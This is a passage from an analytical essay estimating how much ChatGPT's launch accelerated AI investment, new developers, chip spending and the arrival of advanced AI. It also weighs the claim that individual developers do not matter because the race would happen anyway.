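DeepSeek became the best known of the Chinese newcomers. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer, announced a research group for artificial general intelligence in April 2023 and turned it into a separate company that summer. High-Flyer had already acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. Few companies in China had as many. Getting the chips was the hardest part of preparing for DeepSeek, and Liang had done it before ChatGPT's launch, though not necessarily to build a language model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both out when he announced the group, and either could have persuaded him to start it.

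OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, so Chinese companies did not have to fear losing users to it. But they could see that the public wanted a chatbot. Without the launch, they would have learned this from GPT-4 a few months later, and China's response to GPT-3 suggests that they would have acted on it.

### What investors paid for

Private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 figure and about 30 times the 2019 figure, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The number of newly funded generative AI companies rose from 31 in 2019 to 56 in 2022 and 99 in 2023. If the number had kept growing at its average rate from 2019 to 2022, it would have reached about 68 in 2023, roughly 31 fewer than the actual total.

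The increase in investment depended on a few very large deals. One was Microsoft's reported $10 billion for OpenAI, which the two companies had begun to discuss before ChatGPT launched. If the 2023 total includes that sum, everyone else invested about $15 billion, still more than five times the 2022 total.

Total private investment in AI fell by 7.2% in 2023, to $96 billion. Excluding generative AI, it fell by about 30%, from about $101 billion in 2022 to about $71 billion in 2023. Investors were moving money towards companies whose AI generated text and images, and away from those that made other products, such as software for hospitals or self-driving cars. Part of the shift may have been a change of label, because after ChatGPT founders looking for money had a good reason to describe their companies as "generative". According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held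 generative AI companies* (2026), the data source identifies such companies by keywords and industry tags and may misclassify some.

Total private investment in AI fell from $113 billion in 2022 to $104 billion in 2023, then rose to $151 billion in 2024 and $345 billion in 2025, according to the revised series in Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Generative AI received $171 billion of the 2025 total. By 2025, investors had seen three years of better models and fast-growing revenue, so ChatGPT's launch probably doesn't explain most of their decisions.

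These figures exclude what Google, Microsoft and other listed companies spent internally, and they are a poor guide to investment in China. Stanford HAI counted $12.4 billion of private AI investment there in 2025, compared with $286 billion in the United States. But state-run Chinese funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the government had decided on much of that spending long before ChatGPT.

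### Data centres and chips

The largest cloud companies were already spending heavily before the launch, so their budgets give a longer view. The table combines their capital spending, from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, with data centre revenue from the accounts of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI models. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its revenue in the 2022 row runs to January 2023.

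| Year | Cloud companies' capital spending | Change | Nvidia's data centre revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | | $6.7 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | $10.6 billion | +58% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | $15.0 billion | +41% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | $47.5 billion | +217% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | $115.2 billion | +142% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | $193.7 billion | +68% |

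Capital spending fell slightly in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that quarterly spending and new capacity had "ballooned" since the launch, which is true of the three years as a whole but not of 2023. Between 2020 and 2022, spending had grown by about 28% a year. At that pace, it would have reached $261 billion in 2024 and $334 billion in 2025. Actual spending did not pass that trend until 2025. This comparison may somewhat understate ChatGPT's effect, since the pandemic had raised demand for online services and the earlier pace might not have lasted.

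The measured growth in spending depends a good deal on the starting date. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found growth of 70% a year, but it counted from GPT-4's release rather than ChatGPT's, so it started in a year of unusually low spending. Counted from 2020, spending rose steeply, paused, and then rose even more steeply. Epoch AI's figure also included Oracle and some leased equipment.

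Nvidia's data centre revenue more than tripled in 2023, even as its biggest customers' total budgets shrank. Those customers bought AI chips with money they would once have spent on ordinary servers, and Amazon was also spending less on warehouses. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $3.8 billion in the quarter to October 2022, $3.6 billion in the quarter that included the launch, and $4.3 billion in the next. It then jumped to $10.3 billion in the quarter to July 2023.

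That leap came at least five months after the launch. Nvidia takes time to fill orders, so the delay is consistent with ChatGPT as the cause, but equally consistent with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March. Nvidia had also just started selling a much better chip, the H100, in large numbers.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It mentioned the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 together with the arrival of the H100. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 does about 3.2 times as many of the relevant calculations per second as the A100 it replaced. If buyers had switched completely from A100s to H100s during 2023, the number of chips sold would have had to grow only about 1.9-fold to produce the sixfold rise. Buyers didn't all switch that fast, so the H100's higher speed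 accounts for less of the growth than this suggests. But Nvidia had announced the H100 in March 2022 and would have sold it with or without ChatGPT.

For much of 2023, customers wanted more H100s than Nvidia could deliver, mainly because its manufacturer, TSMC, lacked capacity for one step in packaging them. When a factory is at full capacity, extra orders lengthen the queue and raise prices without putting more chips into data centres. Without ChatGPT's launch, the queue might therefore have been shorter in spring 2023, though the number of chips delivered might have changed much less. But the longer queue also gave TSMC a reason to expand sooner, so some of the chips delivered in 2024 may have been made because of the rush in early 2023.

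### Why the date is not enough

A jump after November 2022 would not be good evidence that the launch caused it, because a great deal else had changed. Image generators had already excited investors that year. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in August and raised about $100 million in October. Jasper, which sold a writing tool built on OpenAI's models, raised $125 million the same month. Both deals count towards 2022's modest total, but they suggest that investment had begun to pick up before ChatGPT.

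The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023, which made risky young companies less attractive to investors and reduced venture funding in general. A simple comparison of 2022 with 2023 could therefore understate how much investors' enthusiasm for generative AI had grown. GPT-4 skews the same comparison in the opposite direction by making ChatGPT look more important than it was. Nobody can separate these effects using annual totals.

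### Studies that try to isolate the launch

Researchers can do better by looking at a very short period, or by comparing companies the launch should have affected with companies it should not have affected. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues did both in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024). They used a language model to classify 19,265 work tasks by whether ChatGPT could help with them, then calculated the share of each listed American company's work made up of tasks it could help with. They sorted the companies into five groups by that share and followed their share prices from 30 November to 14 December 2022.

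Shares in the most exposed group outperformed those in the least exposed by 0.44 percentage points a day, or almost 5% over the two weeks. The two groups had not obviously diverged before the launch, and the gap didn't close afterwards. The result held when the economists allowed for general market movements and when they left out technology companies. OpenAI released GPT-4 three months later, so that release cannot explain the difference.

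This is probably the cleanest evidence that the launch itself changed what investors believed. But the companies in the exposed group were mostly businesses with many office workers, which might cut costs if software did some of the work, rather than AI developers. Investors can expect a bank to save on salaries without funding a new laboratory. The study also doesn't show how much later investors would have learned the same thing without the launch. If GPT-4 had been the public's introduction to chatbots, the 5% might have appeared in March instead.

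Other studies found more limited effects on share prices. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) reports that Pietrzak (2023) saw little market response when companies mentioned ChatGPT in their official filings, and that Bughin found significant gains only for companies that had invested heavily in AI. Investors apparently distinguished between companies that merely mentioned ChatGPT and those that stood to gain.

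Venture funding is more relevant to whether new developers entered the field. Carta, which makes software that start-ups use to track their shareholders, reported on Series A rounds among companies on its platform. A Series A is usually a start-up's first large funding round. AI companies raised $754 million in these rounds in the first quarter of 2023, 58% more than in the previous quarter, while other companies raised just under $2.1 billion, 54% less than in the previous quarter. AI's share of Series A funding rose from 10% to 27%.

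About half of that change in share came from the collapse elsewhere. If AI companies had raised as much as in the previous quarter, their share would still have risen to about 18%. A more useful calculation assumes that AI funding would otherwise have fallen by 54%, like the rest. AI companies would then have raised about $220 million, which leaves roughly $535 million to explain. Most of the quarter passed before GPT-4 came out, so ChatGPT is a likelier cause than GPT-4, but Bing and the existing enthusiasm for image generators are also possible causes. The figures also cover only one quarter on one company's platform, where a handful of deals can make a large difference. Tech Brew's *AI is gobbling up a bigger slice of a shrinking startup funding* (2023) reported a similar shift across the United States, where AI's share of venture money had more than doubled in a year to about a quarter.

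*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It examines venture capital firms that invested before ChatGPT's launch in markets where generative AI could do much of the work. After the launch, the firms more exposed to these markets made 7% more investments, but their average first investment was 12% smaller. Together, these changes imply that they invested about 6% less in total, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The markets where generative AI could do the most work gained about 6% more start-ups.

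Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found a larger effect in *Prompted to Start*. They measured each industry's exposure by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for the tasks that industry's workers do. After the launch, start-up formation rose by 20% in more exposed industries relative to less exposed ones. The difference became statistically significant in the first quarter of 2023 and then grew. They took this as a sign of additional start-ups rather than founders starting a little early.

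That bears on the "anyway" argument, because if the launch only changed the timing, its effect should fade as the delayed founders catch up. But developers kept releasing better models, so a gap that widened through 2023 and 2024 could reflect GPT-4 and its successors as easily as ChatGPT. Bena and colleagues date the beginning of the change to Stable Diffusion in August 2022. They were studying generative AI as a technology, so they didn't need to separate the effects of individual products.

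*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared small areas of China where an AI patent had been filed in the 2010s with areas that had none. After the end of 2022, new small companies became more common in the areas with patents. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, so the increase presumably reflects the general excitement about AI and the Chinese models that followed.

None of these studies counts new developers of large models. A typical start-up in them buys access to somebody else's model and uses it to sell a product such as legal software. Its payments still help OpenAI and its competitors train the next model. Gupta and colleagues found that founders needed less money than before, but training a leading model takes far more.

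### Would they have come anyway?

One version of the "anyway" argument is weaker for new developers than for a product release. One popular chatbot can take the place of another, but a new developer usually adds to the number of developers, and any later agreement to slow down has to include it.

If each developer had, say, a 90% chance of accepting a pause, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept would be about 66% with four developers and 43% with eight. The decline could be less steep in practice, because developers watch one another and a government can impose rules on all developers within its borders. But it is harder to see who could impose the same rules on xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China.

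The argument is weaker against the claim that the same companies would have entered the field a little later anyway. If ChatGPT led four newcomers to enter in April instead of August, there are eight developers in 2026 either way. The evidence on the best-known newcomers mostly supports this claim. Musk had the motive and the money, Liang had the chips, and Mistral's founders had already built language models at their previous employers. GPT-4 would have given each of them a reason to start within months.

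The launch could still have added developers permanently in less visible cases, because founders and investors don't wait indefinitely. Without it, a researcher who might have left Google in March 2023 could have accepted a promotion in May, and a fund that found no generative AI companies to invest in that January could have spent its money on something else. Dozens of companies were deciding within the same few months, so it would be surprising if the launch had affected only the timing of every decision. The extra companies were probably small, because people who could raise hundreds of millions of dollars would have had the most reason to try again.

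Small companies also tend to fall behind. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Few of the newcomers of 2023 can spend that much. Several older start-ups have already stopped trying. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, returned to Google the same year. The number that matters for an agreement among the developers of the most capable models is how many of them remain, and xAI is the only one whose founding was close in time to ChatGPT's release and not to GPT-4's.

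## How much sooner advanced AI may arrive because of the launch

For people who worry about AI risk, the extra money and companies matter mainly if they bring advanced AI closer. In January 2023, Christiano thought the launch had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought it was more like two to four months. Their estimates differ mostly because they made different assumptions about the money.

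### Two quick guesses

Habryka's figure of $10 billion in extra investment was 2% to 5% of his guess at the 2023 total. Christiano thought an increase of that size could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. The exact effect would depend on how fast investment was growing, how much of that growth had outside causes, how quickly extra money stops helping, and how much progress depends on skilled people. If investment rose by 2% to 5% for only one year, he expected an effect of less than a week.

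Allowing for the launch's other effects as well, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

Habryka thought each dollar of this $10 billion would speed up AGI more than the average dollar spent on AI, because a good part of the money would go directly into building AGI. He had long guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a dollar spent on applications of AI brings AGI closer by only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. He therefore gave the ChatGPT money three to five times the weight, which would turn Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks into three to ten. He raised his own estimate further, to 8 to 16 weeks, because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race and expected the first $10 billion to attract more money.

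A small chance of a huge effect can account for much of such an estimate. If there is a 5% chance that the launch brings AGI forward by two years and a 95% chance that it makes no difference, the average effect is about five weeks. Habryka could have held to 8 to 16 weeks while thinking that the most likely effect was much smaller.

Christiano and Habryka were both guessing, in the comments under a blog post, about two months after the launch. Christiano wrote that he hadn't thought about it much, and Habryka wrote that he didn't know what his multiplier should be. At the start of February, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, more than three times the figure in *The New York Times* that month. Habryka then raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. He didn't specify whether he meant the dollars or the weeks, but if the latter, his range became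 12 to 24 weeks. A bigger audience is a reason to expect more investment, but it is only weak evidence that GPT-4 would not have reached the same audience a few months later.

Christiano had also estimated his own effect on AI timelines. In a footnote he later added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the post that started the discussion, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days. He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI in that period, though not among the top ten. By his figures, the launch brought powerful AI forward by at least as much as his three years of work did, and probably by several times more.

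All these estimates concern when AGI arrives, which is different from when people expect it. By early 2023, the Metaculus forecast for superintelligence had moved twelve years earlier, far more than anyone thought the launch had moved the real date. Forecasters had presumably learned something about models that already existed. One person who had seen earlier language models said ChatGPT hardly changed their forecast, although it made an early arrival feel much more real.

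### From money to weeks

A simple model helps to explain where a figure like Christiano's could come from. It is only an illustration. Suppose that the total input to AI research, in money, chips and people, grows at a steady continuous rate g per year, so that after t years it is e^(gt) times as large as at the start. AGI arrives when the input reaches some threshold, and it doesn't matter how high the threshold is. The launch then raises the input by a fraction x for good, so that at every later date it is 1 + x times what it would have been. The input now reaches the threshold s years sooner, where e^(gs) = 1 + x. Solving for s gives:

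s = ln(1 + x) / g

If research input grows 2.5-fold a year, its growth rate g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If the launch raised input by 5%, it would bring advanced AI forward by ln 1.05 (about 0.049) divided by 0.92, which is 0.053 years, or 2.8 weeks. The saving is this short because input would have grown by 5% in that time without the launch. A 2% rise would save 1.1 weeks.

The 2.5-fold rate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), is the recent growth in the computing power of new AI chips. Among other inputs, the cloud companies' capital spending rose much more slowly before the launch, while training compute, the number of calculations developers use to train the leading language models, has risen fivefold a year since 2020.

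| Yearly growth of research input | Input 2% higher | Input 5% higher | Input 25% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28-fold (cloud spending, 2020–2022) | 4.2 weeks | 10.3 weeks | 47 weeks |
| 2-fold | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 2.5-fold (new chip capacity since 2024) | 1.1 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 5-fold (training compute since 2020) | 0.6 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 7 weeks |

A given lead amounts to more time when growth is slower. The times in the top row are probably too long, because a dollar buys more computing power every year, so computing power, the input that matters, grows faster than spending. The last column shows the upper end of Habryka's weighting (5% counted five times, or 25%). At 2.5-fold growth, his weighting alone gives a range from 3.3 weeks (2% counted three times) to nearly 13 weeks, so he needed the small chance of a very large effect mostly to raise the lower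 end.

If research rises by a lasting 5%, the extra research grows each year because the total is growing, but every milestone comes the same 2.8 weeks early. Some safety researchers argued in early 2023 that even a small push has large consequences if it comes early in a period of exponential growth, which is true of the amount of research but not of the date. Others in the same discussion pointed out that moving an exponential curve forward by one year brings each later milestone forward by exactly one year.

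The same holds even if AI starts to speed up its own development. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. If two identical research efforts start 2.8 weeks apart, they reach every later stage 2.8 weeks apart, however fast progress becomes. But if growth speeds up for an outside reason, such as cheaper chips, both efforts speed up on the same day and the lead is worth less time. If growth went from 2.5-fold to 6.25-fold a year, a 5% lead would be worth only 1.4 weeks.

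The formula also equates 5% more money with 5% more research. The best chips and experienced researchers were scarce in 2023, so some of the extra money must have gone into higher prices and salaries. If half of it did, real input rose by about 2.5%, and the shift at 2.5-fold growth falls to 1.4 weeks.

The assumption that the rise lasts makes an even bigger difference. If GPT-4 would have brought in the same money 15 weeks later, the launch raised the input by 5% for only 15 weeks. If AGI depends on the total amount of research done so far, that extra research would bring forward a milestone three years after the launch by about nine hours, because developers would by then be doing more than fifteen times as much research each day as at the start. Even a full year at 5% extra would bring it forward by only about two days, which agrees with Christiano's guess of less than a week. Nine hours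 is surely too low, because developers kept using the chips they bought in early 2023, and what they learned while using them, for years.

### If growth itself sped up

If the launch had permanently raised growth from 2.5-fold to 2.6-fold a year, a milestone five years away would come about 11 weeks sooner, and one ten years away about 21 weeks sooner.

But GPT-4 would probably have raised the growth rate too. In that case, the launch only started the faster growth 15 weeks early. If the continuous growth rate is g before the public discovers chatbots and h afterwards, starting 15 weeks earlier brings every later milestone forward by 15 × (1 − g/h) weeks. This is zero if the discovery doesn't change the growth rate, 7.5 weeks if it doubles the rate, and never more than 15 weeks, however large the change.

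The cloud companies' spending fits the middle case. It grew by about 28% a year before the launch and by about 64% a year from 2023 to 2025, so its continuous growth rate rose from 0.25 to 0.50 a year. If only spending matters, the launch brought later milestones forward by about 7.5 weeks. This estimate is on the high side, because it treats the whole increase in growth as a response to chatbots.

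AI progress depends on better chips and algorithms as well as spending. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If chips would have improved that fast without ChatGPT's launch, they add the same amount to growth before and after it, so the proportional change in growth is smaller and the estimate falls from 7.5 weeks to about four. Developers also need less computing over time to get the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Including these gains, and again assuming the launch didn't affect them, reduces the estimate to 1.4 weeks.

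That last figure is probably too low, because better algorithms also cost money. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how slower growth in computing spending would affect AI progress. In their model, investment in computing also produces better algorithms, so when that investment slows, algorithmic progress slows too. Extra spending should likewise speed up algorithmic progress. If it did so after ChatGPT's launch, the estimate moves back towards 7.5 weeks.

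These calculations span most of the range between Christiano's and Habryka's views, and the result depends largely on how much of AI progress one thinks money can buy. The shift seems more likely to be a few weeks than a few months. The limit of 15 weeks holds only if GPT-4 would have had the same effects as ChatGPT. The shift could exceed that limit if ChatGPT prompted a developer to start that otherwise never would have, or made a company permanently less cautious. Other effects could make the shift smaller. For instance, Google diverted people and computing power to Bard and later published less of its research.

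Christiano, who had warned that delay makes later change more abrupt, also expected any early gain in progress to shrink over time. In another discussion soon afterwards, he suggested that making AI look a year more advanced might bring forward the arrival of advanced AI by only half a year. Building chips, training researchers and developing products all take time, and impressive models can speed them up only to a limited extent.

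At that ratio, 15 weeks of earlier public attention would again give about 7.5 weeks. The ratio is probably too high for ChatGPT, though, because Christiano was thinking of better models, while OpenAI had mostly made an existing model easier to use. He added that a year shortly before dangerous AI arrives could be twice as useful to safety researchers as a year in 2023, since they would have more relevant systems to study. Getting half a year back later would then make up for losing a year early. He still thought faster progress was probably harmful on balance by that point.

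### What OpenAI asked its forecasters

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters about this kind of effect, and they predicted that delaying the release by another six months and publicizing it more quietly would reduce acceleration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, gives few other details about the exercise.

One early reader noticed that OpenAI had explained why it did not rely on quiet publicity, whose limits it had learned from recent launches, but not why it did not wait another six months. OpenAI also did not say how much sooner it would have released GPT-4 if it had not been worried about acceleration.

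OpenAI published no effect sizes and did not say which "concrete indicators" of acceleration the forecasters had considered. Readers therefore can't tell whether the six-month delay might have put off AGI by a day or by a few months. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental".

If releasing GPT-4 later would have reduced acceleration, then releasing a popular chatbot 15 weeks before GPT-4 presumably increased it. The exercise gives no estimate of how large ChatGPT's effect was.

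OpenAI expected GPT-4 to create demand for competing products abroad, but ChatGPT had already created such demand, as Baidu's chatbot illustrates. The same analysis listed conditions that can speed up AI development wherever they occur. These included government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, know-how that passes between scientists, and export controls, none of which depended on a chatbot.

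### Computing power and capability after 2022

If the launch had greatly changed the pace of AI development, some trend should have changed after 2022, but training compute kept growing at about the same rate. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train notable AI models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It later added many newer models and concluded that the trend had held, at four- to fivefold a year. For the leading language models, a single rate of fivefold a year fits the whole period since 2020.

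Chip sales jumped in 2023, but the largest training runs did not grow correspondingly faster. Many of the new chips presumably went to running chatbots or to the growing number of companies training their own models.

The launch could have had an effect even if the trend stayed straight, because the trend might otherwise have slowed. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending, and estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would grow from $10 million to about $430 million in three years. ChatGPT's success may have persuaded investors to keep funding that growth, though GPT-4 would have given them a similar reason to do so.

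Measures of what the models can do are more directly relevant. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best available score rose by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

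GPT-4 scored about 126.2. No other model beat it for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored a third of a point higher in February 2024. When OpenAI released GPT-4o that May, the top score was 128.8. So the top score rose by less than three points in the fourteen months when companies were reacting most visibly to ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 had been well ahead of the trend, and its rivals spent that time catching up. Any larger response would have taken longer to appear, because a company that decided on a bigger model in early 2023 still had to get the chips and then train it.

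Progress at the frontier did speed up later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, where the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. There was no sign of a change on the fourth, a set of coding problems that models get five attempts to solve without outside tools. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the "time horizon" that METR, a research organisation, uses to measure how long a task AI can complete.

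The break thus came at least sixteen months after ChatGPT's launch. It could be a delayed effect, since money raised after the launch presumably paid for some of the research on reasoning models. But in late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's did not speed up in the same way until late 2025. By 2024 both companies had plenty of money and faced the same competition, so a new training method that one of them used on a large scale before the other is a better explanation than a general increase in investment.

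Computing power may also be a poor guide to how fast AI is advancing. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent growth in capabilities. As Anthropic's chief science officer, he had access to figures that outsiders can only estimate. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations, and public estimates had usually been too high. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

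If Kaplan is right, the launch's effect on researchers matters more than the number of chips it helped to sell. That effect is harder to estimate. More people entered the field and could run more experiments, but some of the best researchers spent months working on products.

### Why a few weeks would not show up

Few good measurements exist from before the end of 2022, so a small shift at that time would be hard to detect. Epoch AI's standard index begins in 2023. Epoch AI has also extended it back to December 2021, but warned that the earlier scores were highly uncertain. Including those scores raises the estimate of the frontier's growth before April 2024 from 6 points a year, measured from GPT-4 onward, to about 8. OpenAI's published curve of how well its models predict text begins with GPT-3.5, the generation behind ChatGPT. METR's time horizon measurements do go back to 2019, and Whitfill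 and colleagues treat the exponential growth since then as steady, with no change of rate in 2022.

Even perfect records from before the launch would not be enough to reliably detect a four-week shift in AI progress. At 6 points a year, a shift of four weeks amounts to less than half a point on Epoch AI's index, and a shift of 16 weeks to less than two. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-4's score alone runs from 120.8 to 130.1, about a year and a half of progress at that pace. The record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 typically scored about two points above or below the trend line. With that much scatter, reliably detecting a four-week shift would require well over a hundred such models on each side of the launch, but Epoch AI counted ten in the two years after March 2023.

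A one-off advance shifts the trend line earlier without making it steeper, so measuring the effect means extending the pre-launch line past the launch and comparing it with actual progress. If the estimated slope of that line is off by one point a year, the extended line will be off by two points after two years. That error equals four months of progress, as much as the whole effect at the upper end of Habryka's original range.

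A large jump in the index just after the launch would not show that ChatGPT sped up progress either. One did occur, with GPT-4 scoring about 13 points higher than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered in June 2023. A statistical test for a break around the end of 2022 could easily lead researchers to attribute that jump to ChatGPT, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the launch.

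## What the episode shows about claims that no single developer matters

AI developers have long defended their work by arguing that if they didn't build the technology, someone else would. In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that he had wondered whether anyone could stop AI from being developed and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran at the time, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

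Nearly eleven years later, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to stop training a system if it couldn't guarantee proper safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. According to *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), he reasoned that rival laboratories would carry on regardless.

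Neither OpenAI's leaders nor Anthropic's have argued that their company makes no difference. Altman wanted somebody to beat Google because he thought it mattered who came first. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company run as Anthropic was meant to be could make AI less risky overall than it would be without that company. He also admitted that being ahead "accelerates the field".

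### Three claims that sound alike

"It would happen anyway" can mean that nothing would change without this developer, that another developer would soon do the same thing, or that no developer can stop the race by itself. People confuse these claims, but only the first makes a developer's choices irrelevant. A developer that can't stop the race can still affect its timing, just as a train driver who strikes alone can't shut down the railway but still makes passengers an hour late if a colleague takes the train out an hour later.

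ChatGPT's launch is a clear counterexample to the idea that one developer's actions change nothing, at least for products and company policy. Google reassigned staff within three weeks, accepted more risk in its safety reviews and probably released its chatbot months sooner than it would have otherwise. Someone who cares only about when AGI arrives could reply that the launch probably moved that date by just a few weeks. But that is still a change, and a weaker safety review can do harm even if the date of AGI stays the same.

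GPT-4 would probably have had much the same effect as ChatGPT within one to three and a half months. This seems to support the claim that another developer would soon have done the same. But GPT-4 was also OpenAI's, so it shows that OpenAI's launch was replaceable, but not that another developer could have taken OpenAI's place.

If OpenAI had closed in mid-November 2022 and nobody else had been able to use its models, there would have been no ChatGPT, and no GPT-4 for Microsoft to put into Bing. Anthropic and Google had chatbots, but neither seemed willing to release one first. One of them would presumably have done so eventually, but the wait could easily have been much longer than three and a half months.

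When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire the staff, and nearly all of them threatened to accept. If OpenAI had closed a year earlier, many of its researchers would probably have joined a competitor and rebuilt what they could remember. That would have shortened the delay, but they would still have needed months to train another GPT-4.

The episode is much less useful for judging what would have happened if Altman had never sent his email and OpenAI had not existed, because seven years of changes would be too many to trace. For example, GPT-3 would not have existed to impress Chinese laboratories, and Anthropic's founders would have met somewhere else or not at all.

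The claim that no developer can stop the race alone holds up best. Anthropic withheld Claude from release in 2022, and the race began that winter anyway. But people often infer too much from this. One developer may still be able to slow a race, and several developers together, or a government, may be able to stop it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, makes this distinction. It describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies and governments coordinate to slow progress, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Agreeing in public is easy, and Nvidia's chief executive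 had already dissented. Still, the companies were at least discussing something that Altman had almost ruled out in 2015.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, supported slowing down but didn't want the industry to police itself. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He reasoned that technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change what makes money. On that view, the race isn't inevitable, even though a developer may be right that it can't stop it alone.

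### A first launch and a crowded field

The size of ChatGPT's effect is a poor estimate of how much any other developer matters. Much of the effect came from showing how many people wanted a chatbot, which could be revealed only once. If a developer closed in 2026, the others would still know about that demand.

A developer's departure would remove people, chips and money from AI research, but competitors would pick up much of what it left behind. If the developer did a quarter of all AI research and four-fifths of its researchers and chips went to rivals, total research would fall by 5%. If research input grows 2.5-fold a year, the field would return to its old level in about three weeks. If only half went to rivals, total research would fall by 12.5% and the recovery would take between seven and eight weeks. Neither delay is negligible, but both are short compared with the years of work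 the developer's staff have put into it.

This calculation treats all research as equally useful to everyone, which understates the leader's influence. Competitors can train models on the answers of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation, and they can steal the leader's methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil from and less worth stealing. A leader that holds back may slow the field by more than its share of the research suggests, while a developer in fifth place may slow it by less.

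### Launching and withholding

A company can launch a product on its own, and the effects last even if it later withdraws the product. If OpenAI had taken ChatGPT offline in January 2023, Google would still have known how many people had used it. Withholding a product delays those effects only until another company releases a similar one. By holding back Claude, Anthropic could have delayed them by about three months at most, and it had no way to extend the delay.

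A leading developer in 2026 faces much the same limit. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that refuses to release a model can usually delay the public's access to something similar by only a few months. If it withheld the model for longer, others would supply the product.

If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private for good, GPT-4, or eventually another company, would have spurred rivals to speed up anyway. So the large effect of ChatGPT's launch doesn't imply that withholding it would have had an equally large effect in the other direction. Kaplan may be right that it helps little if one company stops alone, but it doesn't follow that the same company does little harm when it releases something that alarms its rivals.

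### The fear of coming second

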